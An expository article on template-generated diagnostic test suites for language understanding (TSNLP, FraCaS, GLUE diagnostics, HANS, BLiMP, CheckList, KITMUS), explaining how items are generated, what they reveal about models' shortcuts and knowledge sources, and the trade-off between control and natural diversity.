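# Template-Generated Test Suites for Language Understanding: Control over Knowledge Sources versus the Diversity of Natural Text

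## What a diagnostic test suite is and why it is generated from templates

A diagnostic test suite is a set of test items for finding out whether a language system has a particular ability and where it fails. Many suites consist of short texts that a program generates by filling gaps in handwritten sentence patterns. One such text, from *The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022), introduces two people ("Servin is a judge. Kea is a baker."), describes their meeting at a park, and ends by saying that after a long day "deciding cases in a law court, he was happy to relax". The model has to work out who "he" is.

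The answer is Servin, and finding it takes two facts. The text says that Servin is a judge, but it doesn't say what judges do, so the model must have learned that in training. A model that answers "Servin" has probably combined the two facts, but it may have guessed, since there are only two people to choose from. Researchers therefore count correct answers over many such texts. A model that keeps answering "Kea" may never have learned what judges do, or may have failed to connect that knowledge with Servin. Researchers can narrow this down by adding a sentence that describes a judge's work. If the errors stop, the model could use the general fact when the text stated it but could not supply it by itself.

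### Two tasks and some terms

Natural language understanding is the area of computing concerned with getting machines to work out what a text means. Since nobody can observe understanding directly, researchers set tasks whose answers they can check. The Servin text is an example of one such task, coreference resolution, which involves deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as whom "she" or "he" stands for.

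Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. For example, the premise "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the hypothesis "I have never seen a hummingbird" are labeled neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds flying. If the two sentences are swapped, the label becomes entailment. Researchers can also recast a pronoun question as inference by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and asking whether the resulting sentence follows from the text. If the pronoun refers to Servin rather than Kea, then "Servin was happy to relax" follows from the text, and "Kea was happy to relax" does not.

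A template is a sentence pattern with fixed words and open slots, such as "{name} is a {occupation}." A program fills each slot from a list called a slot pool; the pool for the occupation slot might hold "judge", "baker" and "architect". An item is one finished test case together with its correct answer, like the Servin text with the answer "Servin". With only ten names and ten occupations, there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ways to introduce two different people with two different jobs, one after the other.

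A surface cue is a feature of the wording that lets a model predict the answer without the ability being tested. If one of the two people were a "fireman" and the pronoun were "he", the ending "-man" could help a model choose the right answer without any knowledge of fires. A minimal pair is two items that differ only in the property being tested. For example, replacing "deciding cases in a law court" with "baking bread" and changing nothing else switches the right answer from Servin to Kea. The chance baseline is the expected score from random guessing, which is 50% with two people to choose from and 33% with three.

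The last distinction is where a model's knowledge comes from. Pretrain-time knowledge is what the model stored in its parameters during training, such as the fact that judges decide cases in law courts. Inference-time knowledge is what the model reads in its input, such as the fact that Servin is a judge. Other researchers call these parametric and contextual knowledge. Understanding ordinary sentences requires both. Arodi and colleagues use the example "John saw the newly elected president on TV". A model can learn during training what a president does and what a TV is, but not who this particular John is. It also can't reliably learn who the president is, since elections happen after training ends.

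### Diagnosis and average performance

Language systems are usually scored on benchmarks, many of which consist of text that people wrote for their own purposes. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing tasks, with material that includes sentences from movie reviews, sentence pairs from online news, and pairs of questions that users had posted on Quora. A system that does well on a large sample of movie reviews will probably do well on more movie reviews. The score is useful for that prediction but much less useful for explaining why the system fails, because a single sentence from a review may combine a negation, a rare word and a joke.

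*Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) defines a diagnostic dataset as one used to pinpoint where models struggle, not as a test set for model performance. An example in *A Diagnostic Tool for German Syntax* (Nerbonne, Netter and colleagues, 1993) shows how the two purposes differ. Two imaginary systems are equal except that one is better at linking words across several clauses and the other is better at simple clauses. This diagnosis is complete, but nobody can say which system is better without deciding how much each construction matters. Most people would put simple clauses first here, but Nerbonne and colleagues saw no such consensus for real systems, which have dozens of these differences.

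### The handwritten suites of the 1990s

Test suites are older than language models. In 1987 researchers at Hewlett-Packard distributed a suite for English that became the best known of its time, and by 1993 Nerbonne and colleagues were building one for German. They gave several reasons for writing sentences instead of gathering them from natural text. It is easier to write a full range of constructions, or a very specific combination of them, than to find examples. Written sentences can also keep to a small vocabulary, which lets the same suite run on many systems. Natural text does contain ungrammatical sentences, which a good parser should reject, but they aren't labeled as errors. Nerbonne and colleagues also compared constructed data to the controls in an experimental science, and this comparison is still the core of the case for artificial test items.

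A European project, TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing), took up this work from December 1993 to March 1996. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues report in *TSNLP* that it produced some 5,000 items each for English, French and German, nearly two thirds of them ungrammatical. The project made the ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering a part. For example, reordering turns "He saw the boy" into "He the boy saw", and the two sentences form a minimal pair for word order. To limit the effect of other features of the sentence, the guidelines asked test writers to use few words, avoid ambiguous ones unless ambiguity was being tested, write plain statements and leave out modifiers.

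The French items were then used to test a commercial grammar checker. It handled agreement well, both in clauses and in noun phrases. It handled complementation (which objects and clauses a word requires) poorly, especially in adjective phrases, and it could not fully analyse 19% of the items. A test suite is meant to produce results like these, which show a developer which part of the grammar to repair.

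Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), who helped make TSNLP, compared test suites with test corpora (collections of naturally occurring text) in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing* and judged the two complementary. A suite can list every type of noun phrase from the simplest upwards, and it can keep the vocabulary constant so that an unknown word is not mistaken for a failure of grammar. A corpus can do neither, and its complex sentences make it hard to isolate one phenomenon. But everything in a corpus really occurs, whereas critics could object that some of the phenomena in a suite never occur in real life. Balkan (1994), in *Test Suites*, added that people often see suite examples as "contrived". She also thought that any suite needed weights reflecting how frequent each phenomenon is in real text before it could be a really useful evaluation tool.

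TSNLP dealt with syntax, and its makers doubted that the method would work much beyond it, since meaning so often depends on context. A second European project, FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics), applied the method to meaning and published a suite of inference problems in January 1996. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) argued that the ability to draw inferences is part of understanding a language, so inference is the best test of a system's semantic capacity. Each problem gives one or more premises and a question, usually answered "yes", "no" or "don't know". "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not imply that no delegate finished the report, since one may have finished it late.

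People wrote all of these problems by hand, but the quantifier section looks much like the output of a template. It combines sixteen quantifying expressions, such as "every", "most", "few" and "at most", with five patterns of inference to make eighty problems. Many neighbouring problems differ in little more than the quantifier.

Cooper and colleagues insisted on including inferences that do not hold, because a suite with only valid ones would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney puts the suite into machine-readable form and counts 346 problems. The answer is a plain "yes" for 52% of them, "don't know" for 27% and "no" for 9%, while the rest have more complicated answers. Including invalid inferences therefore gave only partial protection, since a program that always answered "yes" would be right about half the time, well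 above the one-in-three score of random guessing.

The FraCaS report describes two other limits. Its list omits the great majority of inference patterns. Some of its problems are also so elementary that solving them in isolation "should perhaps not be counted for very much". Confirming the same inference from a substantial stretch of text would count for more, because a system must first find the relevant sentences among many irrelevant ones.

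The FraCaS project ran no evaluations with the suite. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* also points out that the set is too small to support much extrapolation. FraCaS is still used, though, and *COLE* (2025), a benchmark for French, includes a French version of it to test current language models.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

In 2018 Wang and colleagues published a diagnostic set alongside the nine tasks of their benchmark. They based their list of phenomena loosely on FraCaS but started from real sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers. For each phenomenon they looked for a sentence that could easily be made to show it, and edited it in two ways to get a pair with nearly the same words. They labelled each pair in both directions, which gave about 1,100 items. Each item carries tags for the phenomena it shows, from a list of 33 that includes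 double negation, relative clauses and world knowledge.

The tags revealed differences that the total scores hid. Wang and colleagues scored systems with a correlation measure on which 0 means no better than uninformed guessing and 100 means perfect agreement with the labels. Over the whole set, their basic system scored 21, and a variant with ELMo, a method that represents each word based on the sentence it appears in, scored 20. But on double negation the basic system scored 4 and the variant 42, while on negation inside words (as in "unhappy") the basic system scored 53 and the variant 20. These figures need some caution, because 1,100 items spread over 33 phenomena leave only a few dozen for many of them. Six researchers who labelled a sample averaged 80, far higher than any of the systems.

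Wang and colleagues did not expect performance on the diagnostic set to reflect overall performance or to show how well a system would generalise in applications. They had picked the examples by hand, and inference, they wrote, is "a task with no natural input distribution". Hardly anyone outside a laboratory writes premises and hypotheses in pairs, so a set of pairs, unlike a collection of movie reviews, has no larger population to represent. Wang and colleagues offered the set for analysing errors and comparing models, not as a benchmark, and advised comparing different models on the same category rather than one category with another. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the set this way, breaking down the gains and losses of large language models by its linguistic categories.

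### Why generate the items, and what it costs

Writing test items by hand is slow, and Balkan and colleagues called it "labour-intensive and error-prone". TSNLP already produced part of its data with a program that used a small grammar to generate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences together. Templates are a simpler way to automate the work. The designer writes a few patterns and lists the words that can fill each slot, and a program combines them, so a phenomenon that had thirty handwritten items can have two thousand. The program also generates the correct answers, because it records which name it put beside which occupation.

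Language models add a reason for using templates that did not apply in the 1990s. A modern model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so if a test item concerns a real judge, it is hard to tell whether the model took his profession from the item or from its training data. With a template, the designer decides which facts appear in the text and can invent people who do not appear in the training data. Arodi and colleagues give this control over the source of knowledge as their main reason for using templates, and note that natural data may not allow it.

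Whatever the designer of a test suite fixes no longer varies as it does in real text. Each restriction in the TSNLP guidelines has this effect. Leaving out ambiguous words keeps ambiguity from disturbing a test of agreement, but the test then lacks a common feature of real text. The same goes for leaving out questions, modifiers and long sentences.

de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, found the effect in several datasets of synthetic language. One set of instructions for a simulated agent has a vocabulary of a few dozen words. In a set of templated questions about images, the only pronouns are those that the authors happened to write into the templates. Letting a program combine phrases more freely brings in variety, but often of a kind that no person would produce, such as a question that strings together so many film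 credits that readers struggle to follow it. In an artificial restaurant dialogue the customer changes the booking four times in a row, and each time the assistant gives the same reply, word for word.

The designer also sets how often each construction appears. A program can generate as many items for a rare construction as for a common one, so an average over the items reflects the proportions the designer chose. Nerbonne and colleagues said their catalogue lacked information on relative frequency, which they considered crucial. At the end of TSNLP, Lehmann and colleagues still listed tools for relating the items to corpora as future work.

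## How templates are turned into labelled test items

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) includes two templates about passive sentences in its test suite. A small version of these can show every step from a sentence pattern to a labelled item.

### A generator step by step

The designer starts by choosing a phenomenon and working out what a model must get right about it. In "The doctor was paid by the actor", the actor did the paying. It follows that the actor paid the doctor, but not that the doctor paid the actor. This gives one pattern for the premise and two for the hypothesis:

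- Premise: "The {N1} {was/were} {V} by the {N2}."
- Hypothesis that follows: "The {N2} {V} the {N1}."
- Hypothesis that does not follow: "The {N1} {V} the {N2}."

The next step is to build the slot pools, where each word is listed with the features the program needs to use it correctly. Nouns need a number, because "doctor" takes "was" and "doctors" takes "were". Verbs must be transitive, or the program will write "The doctor was slept by the actor." Irregular verbs need both a past tense and a participle, such as "saw" and "seen". Other phenomena need other features, such as gender for a template with "herself", or animacy for one with "was respected by", since a picture can't respect anyone.

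The designer also states constraints between slots. Here N1 and N2 must be different nouns, and "was" or "were" must agree with N1. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) introduces ZhoBLiMP, a Chinese suite with a web page where linguists enter such rules as short codes. The paper's example, "pos:PN mPos:0 mPro:gender", picks a word of class PN that matches the first word of the template in gender. Constraints can also be arithmetic. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a cooking problem from the GSM-Symbolic templates in which the number of shrimps must be divisible by the number that fit in one batch.

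In pseudocode, the whole generator looks like this:

```
nouns = 10 nouns, singular and plural     (doctor/doctors, actor/actors, ...)
verbs = 8 transitive verbs, two forms     (paid/paid, saw/seen, ...)

for each noun form N1:
  for each noun form N2 of a different noun:
    for each verb V:
      be = "was" if N1 is singular, else "were"
      premise = "The" N1 be V.participle "by the" N2
      save (premise, "The" N2 V.past "the" N1, entailment)
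      save (premise, "The" N1 V.past "the" N2, non-entailment)

draw 1,000 items at random for each label
have people label a few of them
```

N1 has 20 choices, N2 has 18 and the verb has 8, which makes 20 × 18 × 8 = 2,880 premises and 5,760 items. Designers usually keep only a random sample so that a template with large pools doesn't outweigh the others.

The program copies the label that the designer attached to the pattern without analysing the sentences it generates, so all the items are labelled correctly only if that label holds for every possible filling. Suppose the designer adds "met" as a ninth verb. If the doctor was met by the actor, then the doctor also met the actor, but the program will still label that pair as a non-entailment. The new verb adds 720 items, and half of them have the wrong label. The last step, a check by people, matters because it can catch such errors.

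### HANS and three suspected shortcuts

The passive templates belong to HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a suite that McCoy and colleagues built to find out whether inference models rely on shortcuts. They suspected three:

| Shortcut | Assumption | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
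| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The suspicion came from such models' training data. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, with hypotheses written by paid online workers. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence shortcut, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent shortcut. Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the overlap shortcut, because 133 of them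 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut for those 133 pairs, based on negation, and still use the overlap shortcut elsewhere.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, so half of the 30,000 items are entailments. The failing templates for the constituent shortcut use "if" and "unless", verbs such as "said", the word "or", and adverbs such as "probably". They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, though most readers would assume not.

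Two controls on the vocabulary rule out other explanations for a model's answers. The nouns and verbs are plausible in any combination, so no item pairs "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because books don't read. If a template depends on the grammar of a particular verb, that verb had to appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction involved. Without this rule, a model might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" only because its training data had no examples of "believed" followed by a clause.

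McCoy and colleagues then tested four models trained on MNLI. DA compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order, ESIM processes the words in order, and SPINN uses a parse tree. BERT, one of the best models of the time, was first trained on a large amount of general text. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, with the HANS items split by shortcut and correct label.

| Model | MNLI test set | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
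|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The separate scores show that the four models answered "entailment" to almost every item in HANS, as they would if they had learned the shortcuts. Their average scores of 50% to 55% therefore don't come from guessing between the two labels. BERT did better on a few templates, scoring about 50% on clauses after words like "if" and "unless", and 39% on items such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which doesn't entail that the presidents saw the tourists. It scored 0% on plain swaps of subject and object.

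HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Of 200 online workers, the 95 who passed ten easy control questions got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97%. The online workers were about equally accurate on both labels, with 75% right on entailed items and 77% on the rest, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

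These scores date from 2019, and adding HANS-like items to the training data soon raised them sharply. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six larger models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families without training them on inference. The models did poorly with no solved examples in the prompt and much better with even one. Madaan and colleagues also searched the training data of two of their own models for passages from HANS and found almost none, which is an advantage of generated sentences.

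The one-sided pattern has not disappeared, at least in small models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, on 1,000 MNLI pairs. It then scored 92% or more on MNLI and 99.9% on the entailed half of HANS, but 39.2% on the other half. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1% on the two halves. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a total of 52.3% across both halves for the smaller Gemma 3 1B, which could result from guessing or from answering "entailment" nearly every time.

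### BLiMP and the comparison of probabilities

*BLiMP* (Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar without requiring the model to output a label. It contains 1,000 generated sentence pairs for each of 67 types of contrast, called paradigms. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The paradigms cover twelve phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and the places where "ever" may appear ("The truck has ever tipped over" is unacceptable).

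Linguists wrote the templates, which fix the order of the phrases in both sentences of a pair. A script fills them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, compared with fewer than 200 in two earlier generated datasets. The entries carry enough grammatical and semantic features for the script to build parts of a sentence. If a template calls for a verb phrase of any kind, the script draws a verb, looks up what the verb requires, generates a suitable object or clause, and puts the same phrase into both sentences. Items from one template can therefore differ in structure, while the two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary entry.

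The scoring rule uses what a language model computes anyway. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. The model gets a pair right if

P(acceptable sentence) > P(unacceptable sentence).

In the example, both sentences begin with "The cats", so that part cancels out. What remains is a comparison of two products:

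P(annoy | The cats) × P(Tim | The cats annoy) and P(annoys | The cats) × P(Tim | The cats annoys).

The overall score is the share of pairs the model gets right, and random guessing would score 50%. The method requires no further training on labelled sentences, so the score reflects what the model learned from ordinary text.

The rule only works if the probabilities differ because of grammar alone. Every additional word multiplies the total by another number below one, so this scoring method penalises longer sentences, as *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart, points out. The two sentences are therefore kept the same length. Words after the critical one can also affect the result. A model might give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" because "numerous" so often follows "are", even if it doesn't give "are" a high probability after "The cats". Warstadt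 and colleagues compared their rule with methods that stop at the critical word and found similar results overall, though not for every phenomenon.

GPT-2, the best of the four models tested in 2019, scored 81.5%. Two other neural models scored just under 70%, and a simple model that sees only the four preceding words scored 61.2%. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 came within about two points of people on the agreement phenomena but was 14 points behind on islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is grammatical, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not.

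### CheckList and its three types of test

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took their approach from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. In their method, CheckList, the tester starts with a list of capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. Their main examples come from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

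A minimum functionality test consists of simple items with known labels. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." yields negative sentences such as "I didn't love the food." Google's commercial system failed 76.4% of the items from this template.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets to airlines, for example "Cuba" with "Canada". Google's system changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases.

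A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of tests with such additions.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to the text, so nobody has to label the original. The tests can therefore use real tweets, in which only the change is artificial.

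CheckList also helps the tester fill the slot pools. A language model generates candidate words for a gap, as in "I really ___ the flight", and the tester sorts them ("enjoyed", "liked", "loved", "regret") into positive, negative and neutral lists.

BERT, trained on movie reviews, correctly classified 91.5% of the review sentences containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of template-generated items such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Some other failures are weaker evidence about language ability, because BERT had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", while many tests expected "neutral".

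In one experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates and suggested words found 6.2. Templates raised the number of items per test from 5 to 198, but the list accounted for most of the additional bugs. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 may be noise. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) later adapted CheckList's input changes to test large language models.

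### What resists templates

Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, applied CheckList to natural language inference. They wrote 194 templates for 17 kinds of reasoning and generated about 184,000 items. Many of the kinds were easy to express as templates. For example, "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {CTRY1} and {CTRY2} respectively" entails that the first person is from the first country, whichever names and countries are filled in.

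Causal reasoning was harder to put into templates, because what causes what usually depends on the meaning of particular words and not on the form of the sentence. Tarunesh and colleagues therefore used pairs of verbs that describe one event from two sides, such as "give" and "receive". For example, "Katherine taught science to Nancy" is supposed to entail "Nancy learnt science from Katherine", although Nancy could have been taught without learning anything. The team wrote only six causal templates, and these test knowledge of matching verbs more than knowledge of causes. Paraphrase was difficult too, since most pairs in existing paraphrase collections are not strict entailments and often involve changes of vocabulary. For world knowledge, the team had to collect facts from other sources, so those templates have 100 items each instead of 1,000.

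BLiMP's sentence-pair format excludes some phenomena. Ellipsis, the omission of words, is hard to show with two sentences of equal length, so the suite covers only special cases. Some pronoun rules depend on whom the pronoun refers to, which a bare pair of sentences can't specify.

BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI but 59.4% on the templated inference items, and RoBERTa, a stronger successor, scored 90.2% and 68.2%. But the average for a template can depend heavily on its slot pool. For the premise "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}" and the hypothesis "{NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}", BERT's accuracy was 0% with "engineer", 9% with "dancer", 80% with "doctor" and 92% with "professor". The logic is the same each time, so a designer who had listed other professions would have reported a different score for negation. Random sampling can also miss the hardest fillings. When Mondorf and colleagues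 searched for these in mathematical templates, accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with random fillings.

### Odd sentences, wrong labels and the check by people

Templates can produce strange sentences even when the vocabulary is richly annotated. BLiMP contains "Sam ran around some glaciers", and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the suite for implausible meanings and little structural variety. On implausibility, Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) supports this reasoning for pairs whose sentences express the same message, even an unlikely one.

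That defence doesn't apply to items where the model must judge a single text. One premise from Tarunesh and colleagues places Manchester 67 miles from "Pittsburg" and 27 miles from "Kansas". The correct answer follows from the stated distances, but a model that relies on the geography it learned in training may reject it. The item was meant to test whether the model can compare distances, but it also tests whether the model follows the text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

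Wrong labels are more serious. BLiMP labels "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" unacceptable because it treats "boast" as a verb that takes no object, but "The spa boasts 10 pools" is good English. Its labels also follow mainstream American usage, so a model that accepts "Suzy don't lie" loses points even though the sentence is grammatical in another dialect. In other cases, people don't agree on a label. In one template by Tarunesh and colleagues, toothpaste and eyeliner are on the table and Jane asked for the eyeliner. The designers labelled the conclusion that she did not ask for the toothpaste as entailment, but half of the human judgments were "neutral".

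Human checks can find such problems, though they usually cover a tiny part of the suite. For BLiMP, 20 people judged each of five pairs per paradigm, or 335 of the 67,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs judged. A paradigm stayed in the suite if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and two paradigms failed. Tarunesh and colleagues likewise had two people label five items per template.

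Five items are enough to expose a template that is wrong in general, because all its items share the same flaw, but they are much less likely to expose a few bad words in a slot pool. If one filling in ten produces a wrong label and the judges always notice, a template still passes BLiMP's test about 92% of the time, because five random items will usually include no more than one bad one. Smaller suites can be checked more thoroughly. According to *BLiMP-RO*, the Dutch BLiMP-NL has only 100 pairs per paradigm, ten written by people and 90 generated by a partly automatic process and then validated by people.

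## Varying where the needed knowledge is found: the KITMUS suite

HANS and BLiMP test how models handle sentence structure. KITMUS (Knowledge Integration from Multiple Sources), the suite that contains the text about Servin and Kea, uses templates to control where a model can find the two facts needed for each answer. One is what Arodi and colleagues call entity-specific knowledge, a fact about an individual. In KITMUS, this is always a person's occupation ("Klose is an astronomer"). The other is background knowledge, a general fact about the world, which in KITMUS is always what people in that occupation do.

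A model usually gets the two kinds of knowledge from different sources. Pömsl (2023), one of the suite's two lead authors, notes in *Evaluating the integration of pretrain-time and inference-time knowledge* that there are far more people than occupations, so a model processing a new text is much more likely to encounter an unfamiliar name than an unfamiliar job. KITMUS therefore always states the occupation in the text and varies whether the background knowledge is available in the model's parameters, in the text, or in both.

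### One item in three variants

Each item has a knowledge text, which states facts, and a task text, in which people meet and a pronoun refers to one of them. The table shows all three variants of one item built from the suite's templates and word lists. The pronoun refers to Klose in each.

| Where the background knowledge is | Knowledge text | Task text |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the parameters | Klose is an astronomer. Rosenow is an architect. | Rosenow and Klose met at the train station. He shared experiences from a career of studying the stars and the universe. |
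| In both places | The work of an astronomer is studying the stars and the universe. The work of an architect is designing buildings and houses. Klose is an astronomer. Rosenow is an architect. | The same |
| Only in the text | The work of a mirituer is ehemting smorbtly. The work of a johumker is toncing ignaftedly. Klose is a mirituer. Rosenow is a johumker. | Rosenow and Klose met at the train station. He shared experiences from a career of ehemting smorbtly. |

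In the first variant, a reader starts from "studying the stars", remembers that astronomers do this, and finds in the text that Klose is an astronomer. In the second, the text also includes this fact about astronomers, so the reader no longer has to remember it. The third variant uses an invented job, mirituer, so the reader cannot rely on memory and has to find the earlier sentence with "ehemting smorbtly", see that it describes a mirituer, and then look for the person with that job.

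This last procedure doesn't require knowing what the invented words mean. The phrase in the task text exactly repeats the one in the knowledge text, so a program that only compares strings could do it. A high score in this variant would therefore be weak evidence of understanding, and a low score would need an explanation.

The names in all three variants are surnames of imaginary people, so no model can have learned their jobs in training. Each item has its own set of people, and a surname may belong to a judge in one item and a baker in another, so memorising names doesn't help either.

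Arodi and colleagues invented names for 60 occupations using a small language model that writes one letter at a time. They trained it on words spelled backwards and started it with the ending "-er", so that its output would look like job titles. They then removed words that already existed or were unpronounceable.

The situation, the paper's term for what the work consists of, can be fictional in two ways. For character-level fictional situations, such as "ehemting smorbtly", the same method produced new words ending in "-ing" and "-ly". For word-level fictional situations, the authors shuffled existing words of the same part of speech among the real job descriptions and kept the results that seemed plausible enough, such as "controlling the pool of an aircraft by using its directional flight controls".

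The occupation, the situation or both can be fictional, which gives five versions of the text-only variant. In some, a real occupation gets a false description. For example, one item assigns the work with the aircraft pool to a politician, so a model has to disregard its prior knowledge of politicians.

### Precautions against easy answers

A model could pass such a test without using either fact if something else in the text revealed the answer. The table lists the material for the slots and what Arodi and colleagues did to keep hints out of it.

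| Part of the item | Material | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The 20,000 most frequent surnames in the 2010 US census | They dropped surnames that are also first names, which can hint at gender, and shuffled the order of the people |
| Occupations | 60 common jobs from a careers website and US labour data | They removed gender cues such as the "-man" in "fireman", very specialised jobs, and jobs related to a meeting place |
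| Situations | Descriptions of those jobs | They filtered out pairs with similar meanings, such as accountant and analyst |
| Locations | 112 common places to meet | They removed places that hint at someone's job, nationality or gender |
| Meeting sentences | 14 templates | Several wordings, some with the place first and some with it last |
| Pronoun sentences | 8 templates | Several wordings |
| Noise sentences | 25 for each location, such as "Public transports are eco-friendly." | The language model GPT-2 wrote them, and the authors checked that they contained no hints |
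| Pronouns | 40% "he", 40% "she", 10% "they", 10% newer pronouns such as "ey" and "ze" | Everyone in a text uses the same pronoun |

The noise sentences distract the model and vary the distance between the mentions of the people and the pronoun. The authors wanted the pronouns to be as frequent as in natural text, but found few reliable statistics to go by.

Each version of the suite has 2,000 items for training, 400 for validation (checking a model during development) and 2,000 for testing. These three splits share no names, occupations, situations, locations, templates or noise sentences. For example, judges appear in the test items of the parameters-only variant but not in its training items, so a model can't learn from the training items that "deciding cases in a law court" goes with "judge". The suite has separate sets of items with two, three and four people, and 105,600 items in total.

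The variety is smaller than this number suggests. The 14 meeting templates consist of seven expressions, such as "met" and "ran into each other", each in two word orders. Most of the eight pronoun templates are close paraphrases, with someone "happy to relax" in one and "glad to unwind" in another. The 60 occupations are divided among three splits, so the 2,000 test items use only 20 of them. "The KITMUS Test" acknowledges that the suite lacks the full diversity of natural data and that its texts can seem "wooden". The paper accepts this in return for control over where each fact is found, and it advises against using the items for purposes that require natural text. It also notes that the names and jobs are skewed towards the English-speaking world.

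### Checking the assumptions

The design assumes that the items have clear answers, that nobody can find these answers without the stated facts, and that the models have learned what the real occupations involve.

To check the first two assumptions, Arodi and colleagues gave 96 items to six students fluent in English, who chose one of the names or "can't say". The students saw the whole text for 72 of the items and only the task text for the other 24. With the knowledge text, their accuracy was between 91% and 100%, depending on the version. It was 93% when they had to supply the background knowledge themselves, 100% when the text also stated it, and 96% to 100% with fictional knowledge. Without the knowledge text, accuracy was 0% in every version but one, where it was 6%. Each of these last figures is based on 18 answers, so the 6% is one correct answer. Most students chose "can't say",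 which always counted as wrong, so the zeros don't mean that they guessed badly.

These results are good evidence that the labels are right and that the task texts contain no hints that people notice. They are weaker evidence that both facts are necessary, because removing the knowledge text always removed the occupations, and no item gave the students the occupations while withholding what a fictional job involves. People may also miss statistical patterns that a model could learn from 2,000 training items.

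The KITMUS Test checks the third assumption by giving BERT and ELMo, the language models inside the two main systems it tests, sentences such as "The work of a ___ is deciding cases in a law court." It then compares the probabilities each model assigns to the suite's occupation names as fillers for the gap. BERT ranked the correct occupation first for 90% of the occupations, but ELMo for only 45%. The method works only for occupations that the model treats as a single unit, so it leaves out names such as "food preparation worker". It does test the connection in the direction the items need, from the work to the job. The assumption looks reasonable for BERT but fails in more than half of the cases for ELMo, so an error in the parameters-only variant may mean that ELMo never learned the fact.

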